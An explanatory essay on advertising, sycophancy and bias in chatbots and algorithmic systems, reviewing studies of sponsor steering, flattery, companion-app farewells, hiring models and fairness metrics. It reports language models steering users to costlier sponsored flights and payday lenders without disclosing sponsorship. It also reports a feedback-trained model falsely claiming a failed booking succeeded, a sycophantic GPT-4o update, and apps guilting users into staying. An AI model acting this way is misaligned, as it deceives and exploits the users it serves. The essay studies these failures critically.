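A hotel site that steers its customers still shows them a list, and a careful traveller can scroll past the top result and compare prices. A chatbot usually gives one recommendation, in its own voice, and explains the choice. Someone who asks it for a flight may never learn about the others it left out.

People also tend to treat chatbots' answers as advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people sought information or practical guidance in nearly half of their exchanges with chatbots, and note that users commonly assume the answers are roughly objective.

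A sponsor could therefore buy more from a chatbot than a place on a page. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) describe four kinds of influence. The most visible is a mention of a product. A sponsor might also pay for a slant (an answer about back pain that dwells on mattresses), for an action (sending the user to a particular checkout) or for a gradual change in what the user prefers. Qiu and Mei measure each kind by the difference it makes. For a single product:

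influence = P(recommended, with the arrangement) − P(recommended, without it)

If a chatbot recommends one mattress in 40% of its answers under a sponsorship deal and would have in 10% without it, the deal raised the rate by 30 percentage points. Chatbots vary their answers, so no single answer reveals this influence, and users can't see what the chatbot would have told them without the deal.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

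According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling". OpenAI nevertheless began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

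OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence answers, that they appear labeled and separate from the answer, and that advertisers never see a user's conversations. In the steering formula, this is a promise that λ is zero inside the answer.

The design fits that promise. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching advertisements and uses a language model to nominate candidates. Advertisers then compete in an auction that considers both relevance and price. In a hypothetical auction, a bid of $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9 scores 1.8 and beats a bid of $3 with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 1.5. In a standard auction of this type, the winner pays only the lowest bid that would still have won, here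 about $1.67.

Outside testing supports the description of the layout. The marketing firm SE Ranking tried more than 50,000 shopping-related prompts and found ads on about 26% of them, Search Engine Land reported. All the ads appeared below the answer, though about one in seven were unrelated to the prompt.

The layout doesn't show whether the answers themselves are neutral. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. An outsider could compare the answers on free accounts with those on ad-free accounts, but if OpenAI had biased a model that serves both, the comparison would not reveal it. These tests provide no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

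OpenAI has already changed some of its limits on advertising. In February, it said that advertisements could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. Southern reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) that by August the company allowed some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. This need not break the original promise, which covered where advertisements may appear rather than what advertisers may sell. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an advertisement starts a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business and must then remember which of the two chatbots is working for the seller.

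Poorer people may see more advertising in chatbots. Emma Lurie and three colleagues set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that those with lower-income profiles were more likely to receive advertisements, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. People who can afford the more expensive subscriptions avoid advertisements.

Rivals have made different choices. Qiu and Mei collected the companies' official positions as of May 2026:

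- Microsoft puts advertisements below Copilot's answers.
- Google puts them above, below and in some countries within its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results.
- Meta may use people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the advertisements they see on its other platforms, but discloses no paid placement in the chat itself.
- Perplexity, which began experimenting with advertisements in 2024, says that sellers cannot pay to appear among its related products.
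- Anthropic has refused advertising in its chatbot, Claude, and says that advertisers will not influence its answers.

Some sponsors can reach a chatbot even when its operator refuses them. Chatbots increasingly use outside software to search or shop. *Ads for Agents*, a November 2026 study, measures advertisements that suppliers place in the results this software returns to the model.

### When the operator asks for sponsors to come first

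Wu and colleagues tested a design that ChatGPT's operator says it avoids, in which the chatbot itself promotes the sponsors. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers say what they have reason to believe, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant and speak clearly. From these rules they derived seven ways in which a chatbot could serve a sponsor at the user's expense, some of which break more than one rule:

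- **Relevance:** it recommends a dearer sponsored product over an equally good one, brings up a sponsor when the user has asked for something else, or recommends a sponsored service that would harm the user.
- **Truth:** it uses false or flowery claims to favour the sponsor's product.
- **Information:** it leaves out the fact that a recommendation is sponsored, or leaves out a sponsored product's flaw.
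- **Clarity:** it sends the user to a sponsor for a task it could do itself.

In the main test, a chatbot on a booking site had to suggest one of two flights from New York to Mumbai with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500. In instructions that customers would not see, the site asked the chatbot to put sponsors first. One version read, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners." The researchers tested 23 models, running 100 trials for each combination of model, customer's apparent wealth and whether the model reasoned before answering.

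Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a follow-up test, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers recorded whether the chatbot brought up the sponsored one anyway. The table gives the average for the main test and the range across conditions for the follow-up. The last two columns count only conversations in which the chatbot brought up the sponsored flight.

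| Model | Recommended dearer flight | Brought it up unasked | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The models did not make false claims about either flight, and most gave the price. But across all the models, about 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship, although the site never told them to hide it. Of the five models, Claude 4.5 Opus was the best at protecting customers' money but the worst at telling them about the sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed the more expensive flight hardest and was the most open about why. Testing only one of these behaviours would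 therefore give a misleading ranking of the models.

Reasoning also affected how often models recommended the more expensive flight. Claude 4.5 Opus never did so with extended thinking, so its 28% average implies a rate of about 56% without it. But for customers who seemed rich, reasoning raised the average rate across models by 17.5 percentage points.

Overall, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed rich and 49% of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the widest gaps, at 65% and 8%. (The study's introduction gives 74% and 27%, but those figures don't fit the model's 37% average.) An extra $750 or so hurts a surgeon less than a warehouse worker, so the gap may reflect some allowance for what customers can afford, though the surgeon gets nothing for the extra money either. The test also mixed wealth with urgency, because its rich customers were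 going to concerts or on holiday while its poor ones were mostly dealing with emergencies.

The models responded much less consistently to the size of the commission, which the researchers varied from 1% to 20%. A system that weighed its operator's income would have responded to these differences. The models seem instead to have been following an instruction, and to have followed it less when the cost to the customer was obvious.

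The last tests used a general assistant instructed to promote sponsors when this was necessary "for the user's benefit". Every model tried to solve a maths problem when asked for help, but some also promoted a sponsored study service: Claude 4.5 Opus did so 25% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did. The results were worse when the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, and the user was short of money for rent or a brother's insulin. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at most 1% of the time, but the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time. These failures are harder to excuse than the flight recommendations because the instructions put the user's benefit first.

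When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to the flight test to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the more expensive flight less often, but few stopped recommending it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less, whichever side the instruction favoured. An operator that writes a customer-first instruction therefore still has to test its effect.

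An obvious objection is that the chatbots did what their operator had asked. Wu and colleagues call the request a suggestion, but a new employee told to guide customers towards sponsoring partners would probably do so too. The study measures how far models put an operator's wishes before a user's interests. It doesn't show that models favour sponsors unprompted, or that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers. The findings apply most directly to shops and booking sites that use chatbots to sell their own stock.

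### Do the results hold for newer models?

Newer models have since replaced those in the study. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the tests on ten models whose weights anyone can download, along with the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The ten recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. Qwen3.6-35B, released in April 2026, did so 73% of the time. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often when the customer seemed rich. This is good evidence that the problem persisted in the next generation of small models, but neither study covers the flagship chatbots of late 2026.

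A separate test of GPT-3.5 isolated the effect of customers' wealth. Customers with $500 got the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials, while those with $200,000 got it in 88% to 93%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference.

Other parts of the retest are less reliable. Maier and colleagues report that their estimate of GPT-3.5's underlying tendency, 0.81, is close to Wu's 0.86. But their estimate is in log-odds, while Wu's figures appear to be probabilities, because Claude 4.5 Opus, which never chose the sponsor in that test, has a value of exactly zero. Converted to a probability, 0.81 is about 69%, so the two estimates are much further apart than they look.

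The headline rate also depends on which model grades the answers. Three different graders produced rates of 47%, 65% and 71% from the same thousand replies. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models on a related task, judging where an advertisement should go in an answer. Even the most consistent model reversed about a quarter of its verdicts when researchers swapped the order of the options.

For payday lenders, the retest counted keywords instead of using a grader. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned payday loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten models mentioned them in 96%. This method also counts warnings against the loans. The researchers read 30 replies and concluded that the overcount was under 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

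Maier and colleagues tested what customers can do by adding a sentence to the customer's message that asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. The ten models' average rate fell from 47% to 1%. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the sentence also told the models to choose on price, which almost determines the recommendation. Asking the models to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 4%, while asking them to act as independent advisers cut it only to 20%. All these requests protect people who already suspect a sponsor, and most users would have no reason to.

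### Advertisements inside the answer

For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested whether people notice advertising in a chatbot's advice. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product mentions into its replies, and gave 179 people a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. People struggled to spot the advertising, and they rated the replies with unlabelled advertisements more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they called the chatbot manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy.

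The study tested a prototype on a small group, and people who use one chatbot for months might get better at noticing the ads. If the result holds, though, customer satisfaction offers little protection against advertising built into a chatbot's answers. An operator that tried it would see no problem in its ratings, and could find that users preferred the version with ads even though they would have objected had they known.

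Labels are the usual remedy. A company can label a product mention, but it is much harder to label a slant that runs through the whole answer, or the absence of a rival. Qiu and Mei point out that users can't discount an influence they can't perceive.

### Favouring brands that haven't paid

Chatbots can also favour a brand without a sponsorship deal. In *"Global is Good, Local is Bad?"*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) found that language models disproportionately associated global brands with positive qualities and tended to suggest luxury gifts for people in rich countries. This is likely because models learn from text that mentions famous brands more often and more favourably, which puts small companies at a disadvantage even when their products are excellent.

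Qiu and Mei describe research by Allouah and colleagues on shopping agents, which choose products on a user's behalf. A product's position on the page and a platform's endorsement both affected what the agents chose, and sellers could gain market share by rewriting their product descriptions. Sellers can therefore pay a consultant to influence a chatbot's choices without paying its operator. The user may end up with the same inferior product as if the operator had taken a commission, but a ban on paid placement would not prevent this.

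### Training on approval

Even a chatbot with no sponsors may be trained to maximise approval rather than the user's welfare. Developers typically show people alternative answers, train a second model to predict which they will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. Approval is a reasonable proxy for quality because people usually dislike wrong or rude answers, but they also like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy".

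On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. As with the weights in a social media feed, giving approval enough weight makes a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if the main signal still favours honesty.

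OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The update's results on standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval can't detect whether a model seeks too much of it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the test and trial results were good.

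Chatbots can harm users by flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

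Training chatbots on user feedback can produce worse behaviour than flattery, at least in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, a trained model learned to report that the booking had gone through, since users who believed it gave good ratings. In other tests, some simulated users approved of being encouraged to do harmful things, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2% of users were like this, models learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving normally with everyone else.

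Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using another model to filter out bad examples. Both helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The users in these tests were simulated by language models, and the training relied far more heavily on their approval than a commercial developer's would. The results therefore show that training for user approval can produce manipulation, but they don't establish how ChatGPT behaves.

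Developers should not ignore approval. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, and some people want a warm chatbot for good reasons. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained about losing it that the company restored it for subscribers within days. An operator should not lightly overrule a preference like this. Encouragement more clearly harms a user's interests when it comes with a false judgement, as when a chatbot tells someone that a hopeless business plan is worth investing their savings in.

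### When users say goodbye

Companies that make companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have a more direct reason to keep people using them, because many earn money from subscriptions or from time spent in the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. The apps answered roughly 40% of 1,200 goodbyes with an emotional tactic. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt about leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some described the character physically holding the user back.

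In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as neutral ones. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. These farewells resemble the unwanted items in the two-selves model, except that the user has said outright that they want to stop.

The same messages made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. An operator that looked only at the length of each conversation would miss this effect. The audit can't show whether the companies wrote these tactics deliberately, whether training for engagement produced them, or whether the models picked them up from fiction about clingy lovers. But one of the six apps, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of them, so they aren't inevitable in a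 companion app.

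## How does a system disadvantage people when nobody meant it to?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that a system imposes on some people or groups without good reason. It can hurt the operator as well as the people concerned. While a companion app can earn money when a lonely user stays, hospital software sometimes overlooks sick patients even though the hospital gains nothing from it.

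*Bias in Computer Systems* (Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) sorts bias by its source. Some exists in society before anyone writes the software, like the managers' prejudices that a hiring model learns. Some comes from technical limits. If a booking screen has room for only a few flights, airlines on the second screen lose customers however good their flights are. The rest emerges in use, when the software no longer suits changed circumstances. For example, the American scheme that matches new doctors with hospitals dates from the early 1950s, when few of the doctors were married to each other, and it served couples badly once many were.

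### A health score with the wrong target

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access, rare for outsiders, to a widely used score, its inputs, its objective and the patients' later records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, where anyone in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for extra care. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

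The software had no data on race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals used the result as a measure of need. Sick people usually cost more, so cost is a plausible proxy for need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distance from clinics and distrust of doctors. Someone who can't get to a clinic costs an insurer very little, so an accurate forecast of costs makes that person look healthy. The software's forecast was accurate for both groups, as patients with the median score had similar costs, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

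The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those near the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. Retraining the model produced a smaller change. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when a new model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

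The illness model picked patients who accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's patients. Switching to the illness model would therefore have a drawback for a hospital if the programme exists partly to save money. If the programme exists to help the sickest patients, the original score was failing at a goal that the hospital and its patients shared.

Human review did little to correct the racial disparity. Doctors considered all patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who entered the programme were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%.

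### How an auction hides a job from women

Even an advertiser that wants to reach everyone can end up with a lopsided audience. Each time there is room for an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among advertisers who want to reach that person. On Meta's platforms, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the winner is the advertisement with the highest total value:

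total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose a college bids $1 a click for everyone in an auction that ignores ad quality. The platform predicts a 2.5% chance that Anna will click the college's advertisement and a 2% chance that Ben will, so the advertisement is worth 2.5 cents in her auction and 2 cents in his. A clothes shop bids $3 a click for women and $1 for men. Its advertisement has a 1% chance of a click from either, so it is worth 3 cents in Anna's auction and 1 cent in Ben's. The college therefore wins Ben's auction but loses Anna's, although she was more likely to click its advertisement.

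*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) describes this pattern in a test of a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The advertisement ran in 191 countries and was aimed at men and women alike. It appeared about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, even though women who saw it clicked more often (0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131% for men). The gap was unrelated to measures of women's position in each country, such as education and employment, but it was consistent with price. Women cost more to reach, probably because they do much of the household shopping and retailers compete for their attention.

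Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reported that reaching a woman on Facebook cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more than reaching a man, when a click cost about 12 cents. Price could still explain why more men saw the ads, because the average covers only the auctions that the advertiser won. The careers site capped its bids, so the average excludes women whose ad slots cost more than the cap.

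An experiment gave the price explanation firmer support. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones.

Ali and colleagues also found skew that competition could not explain. They advertised eleven kinds of job with the same targeting, bidding strategy and timing. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

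The predicted action rate in an advertising auction can exclude a group of people without anyone intending it. Suppose rival advertisements are worth 2 cents for every user, and a logging firm bids $1 a click. If the platform predicts a 3% chance of a click from each man and 1% from each woman, the firm's advertisement is worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 1 cent when shown to a woman, so every man sees it and no woman does. If equal numbers of men and women had seen it, women would have made up a quarter of those who clicked, but the auction excludes all of them because their average interest is lower.

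Ali and colleagues tested whether users' reactions caused the skew by making stereotypically masculine and feminine photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all American users, the masculine images still reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for the feminine ones. Facebook's software had evidently classified the images even though people could not see them.

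A platform can reasonably show country music to people who are likely to enjoy it, but when it chooses who sees a job ad in the same way, a woman who would have applied loses a real opportunity because of what other women tend to click, and she never learns about it. The researchers' own ads can't show how skewed job advertising is in general, but they do show that neutral targeting isn't enough to prevent skew. Publishing the code isn't enough either. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that anyone who inspected it would have found software that keeps advertisers' costs down, with no sign of how that affects women.

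### People and tastes with little data

A model usually learns most about the people who appear most often in its data. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Widely used collections of face photographs showed mostly light-skinned people.

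In recommender systems, the same shortage of data contributes to popularity bias, a tendency to recommend popular items more than their quality or fit would justify. Suppose 10,000 people have seen one film's listing and 20% clicked. The true rate is very likely between 19.2% and 20.8%. Only 25 people have seen another film's listing, and about 30% clicked, so its true rate could be from roughly 12% to 48%. A system that ranks cautiously, by the bottom of each range, puts the first film ahead, although the second is probably better. Some systems do the opposite and give obscure items a trial, as X does when it boosts posts by little-known authors.

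Users with unusual tastes suffer most of the harm. Himan Abdollahpouri and colleagues showed in 2019, using a public set of film ratings, that several standard recommenders gave people who liked niche films lists full of popular ones. An operator who looks only at averages can easily miss this. If a music service has 95 mainstream listeners and 5 jazz fans, a change that makes each mainstream list 1 point better and each jazz list 10 points worse raises the total by 95 − 50 = 45. The change looks like a success unless someone checks the jazz fans separately.

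Popular things are often popular because they are good, so a famous film is a sensible recommendation for a new user. It becomes a bias when the system keeps recommending famous films after the user's choices have shown a preference for other films.

### When output becomes data

Ali and colleagues note that advertising platforms use the results of past advertisements to decide who sees later ones. This can go wrong even if nobody's tastes change, because the data can drift on their own.

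Suppose a job interests men and women equally, and one in ten people in each group who see the advertisement click on it. By chance, men make 52 of the first 100 clicks. The platform then shows the advertisement to 1,000 people a day, dividing the views in proportion to the square of each group's clicks the day before, which favours the group that clicked more. Men get 54% of the views on the first day, then 58%, 65%, 78% and, on the fifth day, 93%.

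Squaring represents anything that rewards the leader more than proportionally, such as the top slot on a page. If the platform divided views in proportion to clicks, men's share would stay at about 52%, so feedback would preserve the gap without widening it. If it used clicks per view instead, the rate would be 10% for both groups and the platform would split the views evenly. The gap grows because the platform counts clicks without adjusting for how many views each group got.

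This correction doesn't work when a system rejects everyone in a group. A lender that refuses everyone from one district never finds out who would have repaid, so it can't discover the mistake from its records.

Police records have a similar weakness, because officers record more crime where they patrol more. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, so it can't show how far real patrols amplified the pattern. Feedback also doesn't explain most of the skew in Ali and colleagues' experiments, because that skew was present from the start of each campaign, before users had time to react.

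### Language models that read job applications

Employers now screen applicants with language models, which are trained on text that reflects society's prejudices. Researchers test these models the way they have long tested human recruiters, by sending matched applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's identity. In the largest recent American experiment with human employers, which used more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

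Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models in a similar way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs and decided whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

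Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove the old bias overshot and have since moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the test, and the researchers did not examine how developers trained any of the models. Losing an interview because of a name is equally unfair whichever group benefits.

Newer models can still disadvantage women. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with identical work history, education and skills. The models estimated a salary while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899.

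Part of that gap comes from wording. The researchers had described women in warmer terms, such as "understanding", and men in more forceful or technical ones, because real applications and references often do. When they used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 résumés, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they acted as the senior expert. The study used mostly older or smaller models, so the gap may be a different size in the best systems of late 2026.

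*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and found that they gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive language. The effect came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which few real applications include, so it may be weaker in practice.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can select more women for interview and still recommend paying them less. An employer therefore has to test the specific output it plans to use, in realistic conditions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

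### Why a score can't be fair in every sense

Equal treatment has more than one reasonable definition, and a system may be unable to meet them all. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica called it racially discriminatory because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups, a property called calibration. Joshua Loftus and colleagues set out both definitions in a 2018 paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

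The table shows how both sides can be right. It uses invented numbers for a score that sorts people into high and low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 32 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
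| Reoffenders wrongly rated low-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

A high-risk rating means an 80% chance of reoffending in either group, so the score is calibrated. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than three times as likely as those in group B to be rated high-risk.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed that no amount of care can remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends and c the share of its high-risk people who do. Let f be the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then:

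f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same c but different p, they can't also have both the same f and the same m. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels, which holds unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

An operator therefore has to decide which error matters more. There is a strong case for equalizing rates of wrongful detention across groups if a high-risk rating keeps people in jail. But if the rating leads to an offer of help, missing people who need it may be worse than offering it to people who don't.

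All these measures also depend on what the operator counts as the outcome. The health score was well calibrated for cost and badly calibrated for illness, so it would have passed a fairness check that used cost as the outcome. Measuring reoffending has a similar problem, because courts usually know only about arrests.

### Once the operator knows

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the health score's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried having the score predict a combination of illness and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer did not intend this bias when it built the score, but if it had kept selling the score unchanged after seeing these figures, it would have been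 knowingly letting the bias continue.

Meta's record is more mixed. In 2019, Facebook answered a government housing lawsuit by saying there was "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Soon afterwards, Ali and colleagues published evidence that it did. In 2022, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms for delivering housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta settled and built a system that adjusts bids during a campaign to bring an advertisement's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. When the two sides agreed on targets, the Justice Department said court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026.

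Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical advertisements, declaring one in each pair as a housing advertisement. The system reduced racial imbalance in all 18 pairs used to test for it. But the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and in some tests both groups saw the advertisement less.

Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover, but it seems to have had little effect on them. The researchers tested one hair-product advertisement with three audiences. Black users received 60% to 65% of its showings without the system, 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as a housing advertisement, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement. The test was small, but Meta has the data to run a far larger one.

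An operator can know about a skew without wanting it, and may have a defensible reason for leaving some of it in place. Closing one gap can open another, and reaching a more balanced audience may cost more money. So it's more useful to ask whether the operator had a feasible alternative than to ask what it intended.

Meta probably had a better alternative. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and in most tests this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Advertisers can't easily do the same. One obstacle, which *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses, is missing data about who belongs to which group. Another is legal. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the campaigns because federal law forbids aiming a job advertisement at one sex. Meta already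 estimates users' race for its own system, so it could split budgets on advertisers' behalf.

Operators may also be unaware of a disadvantage because they haven't looked for it. Facebook showed advertisers the age and gender of their audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues had to infer race from voter records and the regions where their advertisements appeared. If not knowing were a full excuse, operators would have a good reason not to measure.

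## Is a recommender system an agent?

An auction that hides a job from women, or a feed that hardens a user's political views to win more clicks, can seem to have aims of its own. Computer scientists readily call such software an agent. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that they often do so without assuming it has an inner life or moral responsibility, and that this use is in tension with the word's meanings in philosophy.

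In the minimal sense, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on its surroundings to reach a goal. People disagree about what counts as having a goal, and their tests give different results for the same software. The example below is a video recommender that engineers have trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time on a platform like YouTube.

### Two utility functions

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) calls a recommender system an intelligent software agent. The system has a model of its surroundings, uses the model to choose actions that serve its goals, and updates the model based on the results. Its surroundings include a person, and its reward depends on what that person does, such as picking a video or leaving.

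Burr and colleagues borrow the standard formula for rational choice. For each available action a, the agent takes every possible outcome s and multiplies its probability by its utility, meaning how much the agent values it:

expected utility of a = sum over s of P(s given a) × U(a, s)

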